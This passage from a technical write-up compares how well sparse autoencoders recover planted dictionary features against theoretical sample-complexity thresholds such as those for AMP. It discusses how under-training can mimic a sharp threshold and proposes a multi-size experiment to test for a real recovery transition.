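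The number of samples Korznikov and colleagues used is unknown, but all four designs probably trained on the same number. If so, TopK's success shows that this number was sufficient on the equal-frequency data, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka failed because of problems in training. On the long-tailed data, where TopK found only 43%, a lack of samples could still explain some of the missing rare features.

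SynthSAEBench trains its SAEs on about 12,000 samples per planted feature, and even the rarest feature fires around 100,000 times. The shortfall in recovery comes partly from the narrow width, since a dictionary with 4,096 columns can't contain 16,384 directions however much data it is trained on, and partly from the SAEs themselves.

### Directions that survive bad codes

TopK learned a dictionary that the thresholds predict is too crowded to decode. At this density, the L1 rule gives a minimum of 203 dimensions. The exact boundary is about 135, or 117 if the method can assume positive strengths. The data had 100, so the L1 method should fail to find the codes even with the true dictionary, though not by a wide margin.

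The physicists' equations allow for this. The overlap u of the dictionary is A/(1 + A), where A grows in proportion to the number of samples per feature. With enough samples, u approaches 1 even if the overlap v of the codes stays low. For example, if v never rose above 0.2, the decoder cosine, which is the square root of u, would still reach 0.95 at about 38 samples per feature.

Sakata and Kabashima define success as recovering both the dictionary and the activities, so AMP fails by their standard in this region even though its dictionary may be nearly perfect. Experiments that score only the decoder should therefore show recovery in places where the published phase diagrams rule out full success.

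Barin-Pacela and colleagues also cite a threshold from Garg and colleagues for recovering codes with a purely linear readout. The number of dimensions has to grow like k² ln(m/k)/ln k, with a constant that depends on the allowed error. If the constant is 1, a million features with 100 active need about 20,000 dimensions, compared with 920 for nonlinear decoding.

This threshold is relevant because an SAE's encoder starts with a linear readout. Among the datasets in the table, only the one from 2022 clearly meets it, with 256 dimensions when about 72 are required. The smallest dictionary of Choi and colleagues had 768 dimensions but would need about 3,500, and the dictionary of Korznikov and colleagues had 100 but would need about 680. SAEs learned both dictionaries anyway, so neither limit on decoding determines whether an SAE can learn the directions.

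### How closely the data match the theory

For overcomplete dictionaries, the published diagrams give the number of samples AMP needs to finish only at α = 0.5. Two other diagrams cover a range of α. Sakata and Kabashima map where AMP should work given enough samples, and Kabashima and colleagues plot the highest density it can handle with 10 samples per feature. This leaves three experiments that can be compared directly with a sample threshold. The threshold is roughly two samples per feature for the 2022 data and between 2 and 3.84 for the sample sweep of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. O'Neill and colleagues used 64 samples per feature at a density of 0.19, where the threshold is just under 3.84. Except at the start of the sample sweep, the SAEs in all three experiments had far more data than AMP should need.

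The data of O'Neill and colleagues also match the theory's assumptions best, with normally distributed strengths of either sign and no noise. But the data had only 16 features in eight dimensions, while the theory describes the limit of infinitely many.

The other experiments depart from the theory in several ways:

- Most use positive strengths, while the diagrams assume a mean of zero. In the general equations of Kabashima and colleagues, a nonzero mean gives an uninformed learner some overlap with the activities from the start, so the m/d rule doesn't apply directly. Subtracting the average sample restores it. The minimum then depends only on the variance of the activities, but the point at which AMP finishes depends on their whole distribution.
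- Some use features of unequal frequency. Treating the other features as noise, a feature that fires a tenth as often as the average needs about 100 times AMP's usual minimum, because the requirement grows with the inverse square of its frequency. It needs fewer once the learner can subtract the common features.
- The theory lets k grow in proportion to m. Choi and colleagues kept k at 60 for every dictionary, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept it at ten in their size sweep.
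- AMP and the ideal student know how the activities are distributed. An SAE has only a sparsity rule, which the experimenter may have set badly.
- A narrow SAE has to treat the features it lacks as noise. In SynthSAEBench, about nine of the 34 active features have no latent, which is like adding noise with 36% of the variance of the rest. By the formula of Kabashima and colleagues, this raises AMP's minimum by a factor of 1.85.

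The last point also affects the shape of the curve, because 5% noise can be enough to remove the predicted jump. Even if the theory is right, a narrow SAE should probably improve smoothly with more data.

These mismatches matter less when an SAE has hundreds of times the predicted minimum, but they matter a great deal for any claim that a curve rises where predicted. Maillard and colleagues also showed that the equations behind the AMP threshold aren't exact.

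None of the planted-dictionary experiments in the table ran AMP and an SAE on the same samples, which would be a better comparison. Barin-Pacela et al. and Choi et al. compared SAEs with FISTA-based methods. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) ran another classical algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, on the decoders of trained TopK SAEs whose decoder columns have only a few nonzero entries. With the number of learned values held equal, the encoder's single pass accounted for part of the gap between these SAEs and ordinary ones. But Mendoza-Smith used language-model activations, so the experiment can't show whether either method found true directions.

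### Steep curves and sharp transitions

None of these experiments tested whether an SAE's recovery curve gets steeper as the problem grows with α, ρ and P/m fixed.

| Curve | Problem sizes | Other ratios that change with size | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle against α | m = 50, 100, 200 | density, in most comparisons | steep, and steeper at larger m |
| FISTA dictionary learning against α | the same | the same | steep, shifted to higher α |
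| SAEs against α | the same | the same | gradual, then flat |
| FISTA dictionary learning against P/m | m = 100 only | none | steep |
| SAEs against P/m | m = 100 only | none | flat or falling |
| Matching pursuit against m, Choi and colleagues | d = 768 only | α, ρ and P/m all change along the curve | very steep |
| Plascencia's grid | m = 256 only | none | no full recovery anywhere |

Among methods that must learn the dictionary, only FISTA dictionary learning gives moderately good evidence of a real transition, in its curve against α. The matching-pursuit SAE has the steepest drop, but this is much weaker evidence because training per feature also fell along that curve.

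### How too little training imitates a threshold

Bal ran into a clear example of this problem with a small network that compresses features into a hidden layer and reconstructs them. The network is a model of how superposition arises, not an SAE. In one control, it had 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, so each feature could have its own dimension and the correct result was no superposition at any sparsity.

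After 1,500 training steps, the results seemed to disagree with the prediction. About 8% of the features shared dimensions when each was absent from 95% of samples, and about 82% did when each was absent from 99%. Plotted against sparsity, this would look like a sudden transition. Bal trained the networks with suspect results for 8,000 steps instead, and the effect disappeared. Sparse features appear rarely, so they contribute little to each update and take longer to learn.

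The length of training could easily produce a sharp drop in a recovery curve. Suppose an SAE learns a feature only after it has fired n times during training, counting repeated passes over the same data. If training runs for T updates on batches of B samples, with k of m equally common features active in each sample, each feature fires about TBk/m times. The SAE then learns nearly all the features when m is below TBk/n and almost none when m is above it.

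Choi and colleagues trained on five million samples, counting repeats, with 60 features active in each. If their SAEs needed 30,000 firings per feature, recovery would collapse at 10,000 planted features, which is close to where it did collapse for ReLU. The 30,000 is invented to fit, but the calculation shows that a fixed training budget can cause a steep drop even when there is enough data. Doubling the number of updates would move such a drop to 20,000 features but would not move one caused by too few distinct samples.

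Under-training is a much less plausible explanation for Plascencia's result. In the minibatch runs without nesting, each feature fired about 26 million times during training, compared with 24,000 to 98,000 times in Choi and colleagues' runs. Plascencia tested doubling the number of updates in only one setting, but every setting had a large training budget.

### A decisive experiment

To test whether SAEs have a sharp recovery threshold, an experimenter should vary P/m at several problem sizes while keeping everything else in proportion. Two settings would be enough to start with: the case for which Sakata and Kabashima published exact thresholds, and an extension of Plascencia's data to larger sizes.

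| | Published thresholds | Plascencia's ratios |
|---|---|---|
| α and ρ | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.25 and 1/32 |
| Small (d, m, k) | 50, 100, 20 | 64, 256, 8 |
| Medium | 200, 400, 80 | 256, 1,024, 32 |
| Large | 800, 1,600, 320 | 1,024, 4,096, 128 |
| Strengths | normal, either sign | uniform from 1 to 2 |
| Counting bound | 1.67 | 1.14 |
| AMP starts above | 2 | 4 |
| AMP finishes above | 3.84 | not published; the equations for u and v would give it |

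P/m should take 23 values from 0.5 to 1,024, each √2 times the previous one. The range has to extend far beyond AMP's threshold in case SAEs need a P/m 10 or 20 times as large. The SAEs should have matched width, and in the first setting they need a version of TopK that can keep negative values.

Each point on a curve needs several planted dictionaries as well as several random starts. Plascencia used 20 starts but only one dictionary. Ten dictionaries with two starts each would give 460 SAEs per curve. At the small size, these would take about four hours at the speed of Plascencia's minibatch runs. The large size has 256 times as many weights, but its results should also vary less between dictionaries, so five might be enough.

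Sparsity has to be tuned at every point, because it alone can determine whether recovery succeeds. In Bal's SAE experiment, TopK recovered 11% of the features with 13 active latents and all of them with four, on the same data. With an L1 penalty, recovery rose from 15% to 77% as the penalty increased from 0.003 to 0.1. A ReLU sweep should therefore include penalties well above Plascencia's maximum of 0.01, up to about 0.3. A TopK sweep should include at least the true k and twice that number.

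Every run should continue until doubling the number of updates no longer changes the score. The experimenter should also publish the curves at half and at double the final number of updates, so readers can check that any threshold comes from the data and not from the length of training.

The most useful comparison is with the same SAE initialized close to the planted dictionary. Comparing the two runs would show whether failed recovery is due to the loss or the search. Kabashima and colleagues similarly solve their equations from both an uninformed start and a start near the true solution.

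The other baselines should be random directions, FISTA with the true dictionary, FISTA dictionary learning and AMP itself. If AMP does not converge, its predicted curve will have to serve as the baseline instead. FISTA dictionary learning is slow but practical at these sizes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues needed up to 6,000 seconds for dictionaries of about 10,000 features, and they also ran it with 16,384 latents on activations from Gemma-2-2B.

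Decoder cosine shouldn't be the only score. Bal found that in a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 features with a matching latent at a cosine of 0.9 or higher were "causally inert", meaning that the latent never fired when the feature was present. A well-trained SAE still had two such features. Some of these matches came from ignoring the sign of the cosine, so a latent for the opposite feature counted as a match. Keeping the sign and adding code correlation would catch most such cases.

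Another problem with the average cosine is that its chance level falls from about 0.35 at the small size in Plascencia's setting to about 0.11 at the large one. The curve therefore has more room to rise at the large size and will look steeper even without a transition. The fraction of features above 0.95 avoids this problem because chance matches are negligible at every size.

For each size, the experimenter can then record the P/m at which half the features pass and the range of P/m over which the fraction rises from 20% to 80%. If there is a real transition, the midpoint approaches a fixed value as the number of features grows, and the range keeps shrinking relative to the midpoint. If the range stays the same from 256 to 4,096 features, SAEs probably improve gradually, regardless of how AMP behaves. If the curve stays flat up to 1,024 samples per feature with well-tuned sparsity, more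 data won't improve recovery.
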